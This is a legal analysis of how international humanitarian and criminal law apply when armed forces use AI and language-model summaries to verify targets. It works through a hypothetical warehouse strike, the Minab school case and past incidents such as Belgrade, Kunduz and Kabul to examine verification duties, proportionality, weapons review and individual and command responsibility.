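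States read "everything feasible" more narrowly than the words suggest. Algeria declared when it joined the protocol that the phrase covers what is feasible given "the circumstances and the information and means available at the time", according to the text kept by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Opening a report in the headquarters' own archive is feasible on any reading. Sending scouts to look through the warehouse windows might be possible, but the danger to them could rule it out. Whether a new drone picture was feasible depends on what else the drones were needed for that week.

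### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. The protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) says that no clearly established customary rule specifies it either. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption for persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

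In 2015, the Pentagon asserted in the *Law of War Manual*, its main legal guidance for the armed forces, that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Academics and members of Congress criticized this claim, and the Pentagon reversed it in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes the new text, which requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

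Under the revised manual, a commander needs "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is military. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof but rules out "mere speculation", such as treating a man as a fighter only because he is of military age. A commander who acts in good faith and takes feasible precautions may attack despite "some doubt".

The American presumption covers every object, including the warehouse, whereas the treaty's covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and lawyers could argue about whether a warehouse qualifies. But the American presumption is weaker, because the manual lets the commander proceed with some doubt remaining, while the treaty resolves doubt in favour of the civilian. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts dispute that this is a presumption at all,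 and point to a footnote in the manual that qualifies it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, calls the changes significant but finds that they create confusion about implementation.

Software could express doubt as a number. Vestner expects that forces using AI will define a threshold of certainty, and gives 80 percent as an example. He argues that the threshold could never be lower than 50 percent, and that it could vary with the target and the danger to civilians. If every target on a list of 1,000 only just reached 80 percent, and the percentages were accurate, about 200 would be civilian, which few commanders would knowingly accept. A number makes the accepted risk visible, whereas "some doubt" could mean 5 percent to one officer and 40 percent to another. But the percentage is of little use unless someone has checked it against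 real outcomes, and a model that never received the quarry report could give a figure of 95 percent for the warehouse and be wrong.

The presumption would probably have done little to protect the school in Minab. The treaty lists schools as an example, but officers who believed the building was a naval facility had no doubt to resolve. The duty to verify still protects civilians when everyone trusts a wrong database entry, because it applies even to a commander who feels certain.

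### The Rendulic rule

In October 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through northern Norway. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he had his troops drive out the inhabitants and burn their houses. The Soviet forces did not pursue him. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because he could honestly have concluded at the time that the destruction was necessary.

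Under the Rendulic rule, which lawyers drew from the case, a court should judge commanders on the information available to them when they acted. The deaths of the seven carpenters therefore don't prove that the strike was unlawful. An inquiry has to assess the commander's decision without relying on evidence from after the strike, such as the photographs of the ruins.

A commander's honest belief about a target is no longer enough. In the 2003 Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. On that test, the relevant information includes what the commander could reasonably have obtained as well as what was on the screen, because otherwise commanders could reduce their legal risk by reading less.

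In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The mistake was very like the one in Minab. The CIA had proposed bombing a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and military databases still placed the embassy at its old address. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor reported in 2000 that the aircrew was not responsible for having the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

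The same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence on targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. This limits how far commanders can rely on the Belgrade case. An individual officer may have had no practical way of seeing the 2019 note about the Minab school, but the people who ran the system had a duty to get such notes to the officers who needed them. After Belgrade, they could hardly call the problem unforeseen.

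### Relying on a model's summary

The revised manual's list of example precautions begins with reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information supporting a target. Someone must do this, but it can be an analyst, an intelligence agency or a lawyer. The law does not require commanders to read every report behind every target, and no commander could. The list also includes checking no-strike lists, reviewing approved targets again at reasonable intervals, and getting a fresh look at the target from a drone or another sensor.

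A language model's summary makes it easier to believe that this review has taken place. When an analyst summarizes thirty reports, the commander knows that a person has read them and can ask what was left out, but perhaps nobody has read the reports that a model summarizes. Relying on the model's summary seems reasonable if the force has tested the tool on similar folders, the reader can see which dated sources support each claim, and nothing else in the folder suggests a problem. In the warehouse case, an agency had warned the commander that the images were four months old, so relying on a summary of equally old reports was hard to defend.

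How much checking is reasonable depends on how urgent the threat is. If a drone crew sees men setting up a rocket behind the warehouse, an officer who reads only the model's summary before firing at them may have done everything feasible, because the crew can see the threat directly and people at the airfield could die if the officer waits an hour.

Where a command has set heightened identification requirements, the revised manual also recommends practices that reduce the cognitive biases that lead to mistaken targets. Automation bias is an obvious candidate. One such practice would be a rule that someone must read at least two original reports before approval, and an inquiry could check whether staff had followed it.

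In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Kobi Leins and Helen Durham note that the "available information" on which the manual depends comes increasingly from companies. They ask who is responsible for the accuracy of commercial satellite data, how far commanders can be expected to question it, and what happens when someone has tampered with it. They leave these questions open. A commander can't be expected to check a satellite's calibration or a model's training data, but the armed force that bought them can test both before anyone relies on them in a strike.

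### Owning a tool that could have checked

Suppose the headquarters also has software that compares target folders with business listings, but nobody runs it on the warehouse. The search would have taken a minute and found the furniture maker.

Under Algeria's wording, feasibility depends on the "means available", and this software was available. Leins and Durham think the meaning of "feasible" has evolved with new ways of gathering and combining information. Shoker and Dorsey likewise conclude that a technologically advanced military's capacity to take extra precautions can raise the legal standard it must meet. This seems right, but the duty comes from having the tool, and the law does not oblige every state to buy one. A poor country's army using a paper map might therefore lawfully make a mistake that would be unlawful for American forces.

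Some officers would object that the rule penalizes a force for buying better tools, because those tools bring more duties. The extra duty is light when the tool is quick, but the objection is more serious when the tool raises many false alarms. If the software flagged 400 of 1,000 targets and only five flags were correct, a commander could reasonably stop using it, provided someone had measured its record first.

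A force can also get rid of its means of verifying targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time maps of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database.

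Read literally, a test based on available means would be easier to meet after these cuts, because a commander cannot use maps that no longer exist. That may well protect the individual commander, but it is a poor defence for the government. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their military operations, and that duty is broad enough to cover how a force organizes its staff and records before an attack.

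### Choosing a faster tempo

In *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (Lieber Institute, 2023), the Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, wrote that the law does not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance". Under the revised manual, how much checking is reasonable depends partly on the time reasonably available, so commanders who attack quickly can say they had little time.

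Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not verifying a target when the commander created the time pressure. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so the enemy sets the deadline. But a warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who puts it on today's list has chosen the deadline.

Speed can still have military value for fixed targets. An attacker may want to destroy radars and missile stores in the first hours, before the defender can use them or empty the stores, and every surviving radar endangers aircrews. Some of the first day's targets in Iran probably could not wait. But this argument justifies speed only for particular targets, not for a whole list. Shoker and Dorsey write that American forces carried out more strikes in the first 100 hours against Iran than in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State. An inquiry into one of those strikes should ask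 what the attacker would have lost by waiting a day to hit that building.

The manual's other factors support this reading. They include the risk to civilians from a wrong decision and the military advantage expected from the attack. A building that might hold a hundred children and offers a small military advantage therefore deserves more checking than an isolated radar, even when both are on the same day's target list.

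### Proportionality and machine estimates

Once staff have verified a target, the commander still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Armed forces have used software for part of this task for years. Collateral damage estimation combines data on weapons, buildings and population to predict civilian casualties, generally using five levels of estimate, according to Vestner. One American program predicts the makeup of an area's population from the types of vehicles there. American commands have also used a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval.

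Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, accepts that AI can improve commanders' awareness and help prevent violations, but warns that it may reduce proportionality to a calculation. Dorsey sees the casualty cut-off, which officially decided only who had to approve a strike, as an earlier step toward this. But an officer who works every day with a cut-off of ten may come to feel that nine deaths need no justification. A model's estimate could anchor the officer's judgment in the same way.

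Estimating facts is different from judging whether deaths would be excessive. A model might reasonably estimate that two people are in the warehouse at night and nine by day. Past observations can show how accurate such estimates are, and the commander can use this one to choose a night attack, a precaution that comes before weighing deaths against military advantage. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and no later observation can show whether two deaths would be excessive for destroying forty rockets. A model trained on earlier decisions could at most predict what earlier commanders would have approved, including where they were wrong.

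Vestner describes a computational model that attempts to weigh civilian life and property against military gains, including the attacker's own safety and lower enemy morale, by assigning each a numerical weight. Vestner thinks this makes the law more objective. But somebody has to choose the weights, and that person makes much of the moral judgment in advance, without knowing the facts of the particular strike. The commander who later approves the program's answer may not realize how much has already been decided.

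An average can also hide the doubt about a target that verification is meant to resolve. Suppose a model puts the chance that the warehouse still holds rockets at 90 percent, and predicts no civilians inside if it does and seven if it does not. The expected toll is 0.7 deaths, which sounds small, but the strike will either hit a rocket store and kill no civilians, or hit a workshop and kill seven people for no military advantage. The 10 percent chance of a mistake is a reason to check the building again, and a program that folds it into a casualty estimate makes that reason easy to miss.

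### The case that AI improves compliance

Supporters of these tools see them as a way to protect civilians, not as a trade of civilian lives for speed. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Dorsey cites a 2023 article by H. W. Meerveld and colleagues that makes the case more strongly in its title, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*.

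Vestner makes the fullest legal case that AI can help protect civilians. Constant care depends on knowing what is happening around a target, and AI can increase that knowledge. It can simulate an attack many times with different weapons, and compare targets so that the commander can choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least, as Article 57 requires. Precise definitions could also spread between allies and clarify vague rules. Vestner argues that none of this has to make targeting less humane, because people would still set the aims and the protections.

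The argument for using language models to verify targets is strongest where the law requires commanders to establish facts. Models miss documents, but so do tired analysts, so a model should be compared with what a real staff would do in the same hours. A commander who refused to use a proven tool for finding schools near targets would be hard to defend.

Evidence that forces are getting these benefits is scarce. Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested, and cite Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. That count can't show whether AI reduced deaths, because nobody knows how many people would have died in the same campaign without it. A fairer test would be to give two staffs the same old target folders, some of them wrong, let only one use the tools, and compare their mistakes. No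 government has published such a comparison for language models.

### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must also determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't require states to publish these legal reviews, and few do. Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, but Pentagon policy has long required lawyers to review new weapons.

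Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software needs an Article 36 review. A program that writes summaries injures nobody by itself, so on a narrow reading it is no more a weapon than a map or a telephone. Klaudia Klonowska, in a 2022 work that Dorsey cites, argues that AI decision-support systems should be reviewed. The words "means or method" support that argument because they must cover more than "weapon" does, and a new way of choosing a thousand targets a day looks like a method of warfare in the ordinary sense.

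The wider reading needs a limit, because otherwise lawyers would have to review even spreadsheets. The use of the software is a better guide to whether it needs review than its type. A model that drafts fuel reports could go without review, but the same model would need review before it was used to summarize target folders or rank targets.

Even a mandatory review might achieve little if lawyers asked only the treaty's question, which is whether the law prohibits the tool. A careful staff with plenty of time can use almost any summarizing tool lawfully, so the answer would nearly always be no. A useful review would have to examine the conditions of use, including how many targets each person handles, whether they can open the sources, and how often the tool omits something important. Lawyers would also have to repeat the review when the model changed. If each of the Pentagon's eight cleared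 vendors released a new leading model every three months, that would mean 32 reviews a year.

### Testing a model in thirty days

The Pentagon's strategy leaves little time for this. A memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets the 30-day deadline for fielding new models and makes meeting it "a primary procurement criterion". The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as their users intend.

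The memorandum orders measurements of deployment speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but not of civilian harm. One of its leading projects would develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the 30-day rule covers more than office work.

The White House memorandum of June is partly at odds with this. It calls for "rigorous" testing and gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. They need to publish these only "where appropriate". Its section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention the duty to verify targets.

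Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that AI developers' safety tests leave out international law and military decision support. New laws tend to copy the developers' priorities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could pass all of the developers' tests without anyone having checked whether it omits a crucial report from a target folder.

Thirty days is enough for a basic check of whether a model leaves crucial reports out of its summaries. If it summarizes 300 test folders, each containing one crucial report, and never omits the report, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it would omit one in fewer than 1 percent of similar folders. At half an hour per folder, this takes 150 hours, or less than a week for four people. But at 1,000 targets a day, a 1 percent omission rate would still affect ten targets a day. To lower the limit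 to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 folders and 1,500 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten people.

These tests cover only the model, but the law requires the people using it to do everything feasible to verify a target. It takes at least three months to find out whether analysts stop opening the original reports after three months of good summaries, and under the 30-day rule they may be using a different model by then.

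## Criminal responsibility of individuals and commanders

A commander breaks the law of armed conflict by failing to verify a target when verification would have been easy, but that failure alone is not a war crime. A war crime is a serious violation of that law committed with the required state of mind, and neither the Rome Statute nor Additional Protocol I lists a failure to verify as a crime in itself. The strike that killed the seven carpenters was lawful if the staff took every feasible precaution and unlawful if they did not. If it was unlawful, whether it was also a crime depends mostly on what particular people knew or suspected when they acted.

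Governments often call such strikes mistakes. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue that officials use the word to play down failures, and that some mistakes are war crimes under existing law. Criminal liability depends largely on how courts classify a person's state of mind. An officer acts knowingly if practically certain that a building is civilian, recklessly if aware of a real risk that it is, and negligently if unaware of a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed.

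### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. For wars between states, the crimes in Article 8 include intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 30 requires prosecutors to prove intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

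In the warehouse case, the relevant circumstance is that the building had become a workshop. A commander who believed it held rockets was unaware of this and so did not commit the crime of attacking a civilian object, even if the belief had little basis. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it removes the mental element of the crime. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, gives the example of someone who means to attack one civilian and attacks another by mistake. This mistake is no defence, because the person still intended to attack a civilian.

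Recklessness is not enough for these crimes at the International Criminal Court. The treaty's drafters considered including it but left it out. In 2007, pretrial judges in the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, read Article 30 as covering people who accept a risk, but the court's Appeals Chamber rejected that reading in 2014.

Judges can still infer what a person knew from the circumstances. In two other Congolese cases, those of Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, they accepted that an attack's indiscriminate nature can be evidence of intent to attack civilians. Similarly, if ten targets on a list had turned out to be homes, a commander who kept bombing from that list would struggle to claim ignorance about the eleventh.

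To convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court must prove that the accused personally judged that the harm would be excessive, according to a footnote in the court's *Elements of Crimes*. Coco thinks that people affected by automation bias will probably not have made that judgement. An officer who considers ten expected deaths, finds them excessive and attacks anyway is therefore easier to convict than one who accepts a program's estimate without thinking.

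### "Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of an attack is a grave breach, the most serious kind of violation, if the attacker does so "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The corresponding Rome Statute crime requires no casualties, as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out. But the Protocol covers a wider range of mental states. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote in its 1987 commentary that "wilfully" covers recklessness (accepting a possible result without being certain of it) but not ordinary negligence.

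The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in the Galić case and repeated it in later judgments about attacks on civilians. It was less consistent about other crimes, and in one case it held that recklessness was not enough for murder. The difference between the two courts could decide a case like Minab, where the UN mission found recklessness, which would satisfy the Galić test but not Article 30.

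Lawyers disagree about which standard applies outside the two courts. Some treat the Rome Statute as the general rule. Hathaway and Khan argue that the statute sets a high bar only because the International Criminal Court is a last resort for the gravest crimes, and that customary law still covers recklessness. The text better supports their view, since Article 10 says that the statute does not limit other rules of international law.

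However, the Galić test has less precedent behind it than its wording suggests. Stanislav Galić commanded forces that sniped at and shelled the people of Sarajevo, which is very different from relying on a faulty target folder. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor accepted recklessness as a standard but recommended no investigation. In one incident, an aircraft aiming at a railway bridge hit a passenger train, then hit it again with a second bomb. The members disagreed about whether dropping the second bomb was reckless, but they agreed not to pursue the case.

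Jens Ohlin, an American legal scholar, raises a different objection. He argues that if accepting a risk to civilians amounted to attacking them intentionally, it would be a crime to bomb a rocket store beside a row of houses knowing that civilians will die, even though such a strike can be lawful. He would therefore create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

Hathaway and Khan reply that expected harm to bystanders is a separate issue from doubt about the target. Courts could distinguish them by asking what the attacker was reckless about. An officer who bombs the rocket store has no doubt about what the building is, and the proportionality rule covers the danger to the neighbours. An officer who bombs the warehouse despite suspecting that it is now a workshop risks being wrong about the target itself. A new offence would still be clearer, and it could carry a lower sentence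 than deliberate killing.

### Must an honest mistake also be reasonable?

In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard, and Iran blamed human error. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic then wrote an analysis of mistakes of fact, which Hathaway and Khan discuss. Milanovic concludes that the law of armed conflict excuses only mistakes that are both honest and reasonable. An unreasonable mistake would almost always involve a failure to take feasible precautions, so the attack would be unlawful. He considers the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an honest but unreasonable mistake, because the attackers had plenty of ways to avoid it.

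Under the Rome Statute, an honest belief is a defence even if it was unreasonable, and Coco and Milanovic agree on this. Much of the apparent disagreement about mistakes comes from confusing whether a strike was illegal with whether an individual is guilty of a crime. The embassy bombing could have been illegal, and the United States responsible for it, without any member of the aircrew or staff being a war criminal.

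Hathaway and Khan point out that a reasonableness test comes close to negligence, which the Red Cross commentary excludes. Under the Galić test, a prosecutor must prove that the accused saw the risk, and it is not enough that a careful officer would have seen it. Only an offence based on negligence would punish someone for a sincere but careless belief.

In practice, the reasonableness of a belief also matters as evidence, because the less sense a belief made, the less likely a court is to accept that the accused held it. An officer who says they believed a language model's summary will be more convincing if the log records that no warning appeared on the screen than if it records that the officer dismissed four warnings.

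Ordinary murder law can apply to people whom the law of war crimes does not cover. In 2014, pro-Russian separatists in Ukraine shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, killing 298 people, probably believing it was a military transport. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence, reasoning that shooting down even a military aircraft would have been intentional killing. Soldiers of a state normally have immunity from murder charges for lawful acts of war, but the court held that these men did not qualify. An American officer who honestly mistook a workshop for a rocket store could seldom be prosecuted for murder in this way.

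### Reliance on a machine

Automation bias tends to remove the awareness that prosecutors must prove. Jain (2021) writes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that if a person relies on an algorithm's wrong answer, there may be nobody with the guilty state of mind that the crime requires. A model's confidently worded summary can keep an officer from knowing or even suspecting that a building is civilian. Coco concludes that such a mistake would usually defeat a charge based on either knowledge or recklessness.

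None of this helps someone who notices the machine's error and uses it. An officer who knows that carpenters have moved into the warehouse, but leaves the model's false summary in the folder to fill the day's list, has the required knowledge. Article 25 of the Rome Statute also covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. A court could therefore convict the officer even if the commander who ordered the strike didn't know the summary was false.

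Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, has argued that the crime of attacking civilians should be read to include knowingly accepting the risk of killing them. But *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the Asser Institute's summary of her article, reports that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people work with machines. The machine changes what they notice, and so which risks they can be said to have accepted.

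Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no court has yet tried anyone for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting. She expects the law to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and from acts towards omissions such as a failure to supervise. Courts would then have to decide which errors a user could foresee and understand, which for a language model would depend heavily on training and test results. An officer who had been shown that the tool omitted crucial reports from 5 percent of its summaries could foresee another omission, but an officer who had heard only that the tool was excellent might not.

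This shift is unlikely to begin at the International Criminal Court. Article 22 of its statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Omissions are also harder to punish there, because the statute's attack crimes prohibit conduct, such as directing an attack. According to Opinio Juris, liability for committing a crime by omission seems limited to offences that require a result, such as a death. National legislatures have more freedom. Coco suggests they consider offences based on negligence, or even ones that require no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes.

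However, lower standards might lead courts to punish the wrong people. Bo cites research on aviation accidents showing that pilots kept getting the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. A negligence offence that covered only the person who clicked "approve" could similarly put the blame on a junior officer, while the people who chose the software and set the staffing and pace faced no charge.

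### One wrong summary and four people

The warehouse case can test these standards if the staff divide the work slightly differently. The language model's summary still omits the informant's report, and the strike still kills the carpenters. In this version, the armed group is fighting on behalf of another state, so the Protocol and the Rome Statute's rules for wars between states both apply.

Four people contributed to the strike. An analyst put the model's summary in the folder but had no access to the informant's reports and saw no sign that anything was missing. An intelligence agency warned a target officer that the data was four months old, and the officer forwarded the folder without mentioning the warning. An approver could have asked for vetting but did not. A commander had ordered forty folders a day from each analyst and never saw this one.

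| Person | Knowledge (Rome Statute) | Recklessness (Galić test) | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | No | No | No |
| Target officer | No | Only if the officer suspected that the use had changed | Probably |
| Approver | No | Only if the approver saw a reason for doubt | Probably, if there were clear reasons to vet |
| Commander | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if reports had shown that the pace was causing wrong strikes | Possibly |

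The analyst is innocent under every standard. Nothing available to the analyst contradicted the summary, so relying on it did not even show automation bias. An inquiry should instead ask who gave the analyst a tool whose output nobody in that job could check.

The target officer's case depends on how the officer understood the warning. Most buildings keep the same use for four months, so the officer could not have learned about the workshop from a warning about the date. If the officer thought the rockets were almost certainly still there, forwarding the folder was careless but probably not reckless. A message to a colleague saying "who knows what's in there now" would be much stronger evidence of recklessness. A prosecutor would also have to connect the officer to an attack that someone else ordered. Under the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is liable for assisting only if they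 acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and this officer had no such purpose.

Skipping vetting is not a crime, and the 2018 doctrine made vetting optional. The approver might have skipped it because the folder looked complete, or to avoid an answer from the agency that would have taken the building off the list. Lawyers call the second case wilful blindness. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating wilful blindness as knowledge under Article 30, but no judgment of the International Criminal Court has endorsed this, and Coco doubts that it would also prove an intent to attack civilians. Wilful blindness would be good evidence of recklessness, since people rarely avoid an answer unless they suspect what it is.

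The commander is furthest from the strike but may have had the most influence on it. A quota of 40 folders per 12-hour shift gives an analyst 18 minutes for each. The quota alone is weak evidence against the commander, who may reasonably think that 18 minutes is enough. But suppose a staff review had reported that 5 percent of the folders identified the wrong building. If errors were independent, a list of 100 targets would have a 99.4 percent chance of containing at least one such error. The commander would be practically certain that some strikes would hit civilian buildings, without knowing which.

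It is unclear whether a court would treat that as knowledge. Article 30 covers consequences that a person knows will follow in the ordinary course of events, which seems to fit. But the crime also requires an intent to make civilians the object of an attack, and each bomb was meant for a target that was 95 percent likely to be military. A court applying the Galić test would find it easier to convict, especially if the commander had kept the quota after reading the review. Even then, some judges might consider a 5 percent risk justifiable in war, and the prosecution would have to link the commander to the attacks, not just the paperwork.

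### Command responsibility

Prosecutors might try to reach the commander through command responsibility, which covers a superior's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, they must prove that:

- the accused was a commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control of the forces;
- those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
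- the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that they were committing the crime or about to do so; and
- the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.

The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, so a commander can be guilty with a less culpable state of mind than the subordinate who committed the crime. The test for civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, is harder for prosecutors to meet. The superior must have known about the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

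Article 86 of Additional Protocol I also applies to superiors who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. Article 87 requires commanders to make sure their forces know the rules, to prevent and report breaches, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Article 86 focuses on information the superior already had, so Article 28 of the Rome Statute can more easily apply to a commander who should have asked for information but didn't.

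Command responsibility probably does not apply in the warehouse case because no subordinate committed a crime. The analyst, the target officer and the approver all believed that the building held rockets. If that honest mistake means that none of them committed a war crime, the commander had no crime to prevent. The model does not count as a subordinate either, since on the usual view a subordinate must be human.

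To get round this, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose that the "crime" in Article 28 could be any prohibited act, whether or not the person or system that carried it out was culpable. Coco finds the idea appealing but reports no support for it in practice or case law. The proposal also treats the commander's failure as a separate offence rather than as participation in someone else's crime, and lawyers dispute that reading.

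The usual rule can have strange results. If forty analysts honestly make the same mistake because the quota leaves them no time to read, the commander is not liable under Article 28. If one of them reads the informant's report and deletes it to finish on time, that analyst may be guilty of a war crime, and the commander may also be liable if earlier complaints about deleted reports should have prompted action. The quota is the same in both cases, and the honest mistakes may well have caused more deaths.

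Article 86 may be a partial answer because it refers to "breaches" and to disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility. Failing to take feasible precautions is a breach even when it isn't a war crime, so a superior who knew that staff routinely skipped checks could at least face discipline.

Policy documents about military AI often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander is in charge. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns against using the term in ways that depart from its meaning in international criminal law. The confusion could matter for the House defence bill, which includes a commitment to "preserve existing human command responsibility". The existing doctrine does not guarantee that a commander can be prosecuted for every wrongful strike, but a reader might think the bill does.

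### Discipline after Kunduz and Kabul

Military discipline requires proving much less than a war-crimes prosecution does. A commander can reprimand or remove an officer for breaking an order, doing a poor check or running a staff badly, without proving that anyone knew civilians were present. American military law also makes dereliction of duty a criminal offence, and negligence can be enough to prove it. Meier and Hill explain in *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* that allegations of civilian deaths require an investigation that recommends whether to hold individual soldiers accountable.

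In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. A military investigation blamed human errors and equipment failures and found that none of the personnel involved had known they were striking a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people through administrative measures, and nobody faced criminal charges.

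The Pentagon said "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of charges "inexplicable" and said there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness or negligence, including under American military law. Alex Whiting, a former war-crimes prosecutor, thought the attack might be a war crime under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard. He thought the clearest case would be a commander who had time to reflect but was indifferent to whether the target was military or civilian. The published finding that nobody knew about the hospital leaves open whether anybody suspected it.

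In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children in his family. The military had thought the aid worker's car was carrying explosives for Islamic State. It later called the strike a "tragic mistake". The Air Force's inspector general attributed it to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

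The two outcomes show how much discipline depends on the force's own judgement. Investigators attributed both attacks to honest mistakes, yet one led to 16 punishments and the other to none. The difference may be justified, because the people involved faced different pressures and broke different procedures, but outsiders cannot check this without the full personnel files. A family that had lost seven children would also see even a severe reprimand as a light punishment.

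No report suggests that AI played a part in either attack, so the difficulty of prosecuting mistaken strikes predates language models. Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, and found recurring errors in identifying targets and detecting civilians. They knew of no American service member held criminally responsible for such a strike. A language model adds another plausible source of honest mistakes to a system that already rarely prosecutes them.

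### Which courts have jurisdiction

The armed force's own courts usually handle a case first. The force has custody of the suspects, and in the American system its courts can try ordinary military offences such as dereliction as well as unlawful killing. For grave breaches, the Geneva Conventions also require every state to try suspects or hand them over to another state that will. A foreign court that took up the warehouse case would still need to obtain the target folder, and the accused would probably be absent.

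The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of a member state. A state outside the court can also accept its jurisdiction, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation from anywhere. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member, so the court cannot currently try anyone for the Minab strike. Iran could accept jurisdiction for the period of the strike, but that would also expose its own officials to investigation. The United States could veto a Security Council referral.

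Afghanistan was a member of the International Criminal Court when American forces struck Kunduz and Kabul, so the court could in principle have tried Americans for those attacks. In September 2021, its prosecutor chose to concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the conduct of American forces lower priority.

Even where it has jurisdiction, the court must leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. A decision not to prosecute after a genuine investigation also blocks the case, unless the state was unwilling or unable to prosecute. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield a suspect and unjustified delays inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice. The court must also reject cases that are not grave enough, which might well include a single mistaken strike that killed seven carpenters.

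## The responsibility of states

A state may owe reparation for the seven deaths at the workshop even if none of its officers committed a crime, because carelessness alone can breach the duty to verify targets. A claimant still has to prove that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breached an obligation.

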